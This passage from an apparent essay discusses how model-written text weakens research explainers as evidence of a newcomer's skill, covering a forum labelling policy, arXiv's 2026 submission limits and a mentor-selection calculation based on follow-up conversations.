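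Nanda objected to the policy. He often dictates a draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style, and then edits the result. He thought the rules would have required him to label several of his popular posts, including his guide for newcomers. The moderators replied that the posts were fine and that their detector wouldn't have flagged any of them. A low detector score therefore doesn't show that an author wrote without a model. More importantly, Nanda can vouch for what his posts say, and a beginner who works the same way may not be able to.

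The growing volume of text has also affected arXiv, the main site where researchers in computer science, mathematics and physics post papers before peer review. On 1 October 2026, it limited each author to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while the site improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September and led to almost 9,000 support tickets that month. Authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked model output, such as invented references, also risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026).

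Few beginners would send an explainer to arXiv, but in 2025 the site tightened its rules on computer science review articles, the type of paper most like one. According to The Decoder, arXiv now requires proof of peer review before it accepts these articles, many of which had been little more than annotated bibliographies.

### What still counts as evidence

Some parts of an explainer are useful whoever produced them. If a newcomer reports a mistake in a proof and the original researcher confirms it, readers benefit even if a model found the mistake. The same is true of a new example that works or code that reproduces a published result. Readers can check all of these without trusting the author.

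Explainers are weaker evidence about the author than they used to be. The (1.5,1.5) counterexample, for instance, may now show only that the newcomer asked a model a sensible question. A replication has the same weakness, since a model can write the code. Asking the right question and recognising a good answer are useful skills for a researcher, but a mentor can't tell from the finished page how much of either the newcomer did.

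A conversation is much harder to fake. The mentor could change (1.5,1.5) to (2.5,2.5) and ask whether the theorem still fails without mixing. Someone who copied the example will probably struggle, but someone who understands it can quickly work out that the theorem no longer fails, because equal weights now give the new policy an average of 2.5 and the other two an average of 2.

Suppose, as before, that one applicant in ten would do good research, but all 100 applicants now submit a good explainer. The mentor can no longer use the explainers to choose between them. If 60% of the stronger applicants and 10% of the rest can defend theirs in conversation, six stronger and nine weaker applicants pass, so 40% of those who pass would do good research, compared with 10% of all applicants. However, 100 ten-minute conversations take almost 17 hours, which removes much of an explainer's appeal to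 a busy mentor. An explainer is now most useful to someone who can already get the conversation, perhaps because they asked the researcher a good question while writing it.

AISafety.info, also known as Stampy, held a writing event in June 2023. The organisers let participants use a language model for a first draft if they marked the draft and took responsibility for anything the model had made up. They told people not to do this unless they knew the subject well enough to spot fabrications, which excludes most beginners who hope to learn a subject by writing about it. The organisers also counted help with other people's articles towards applications for their paid fellowship, and asked each applicant who had helped them most. After a weekend of working together, the writers could say whose corrections had been useful.
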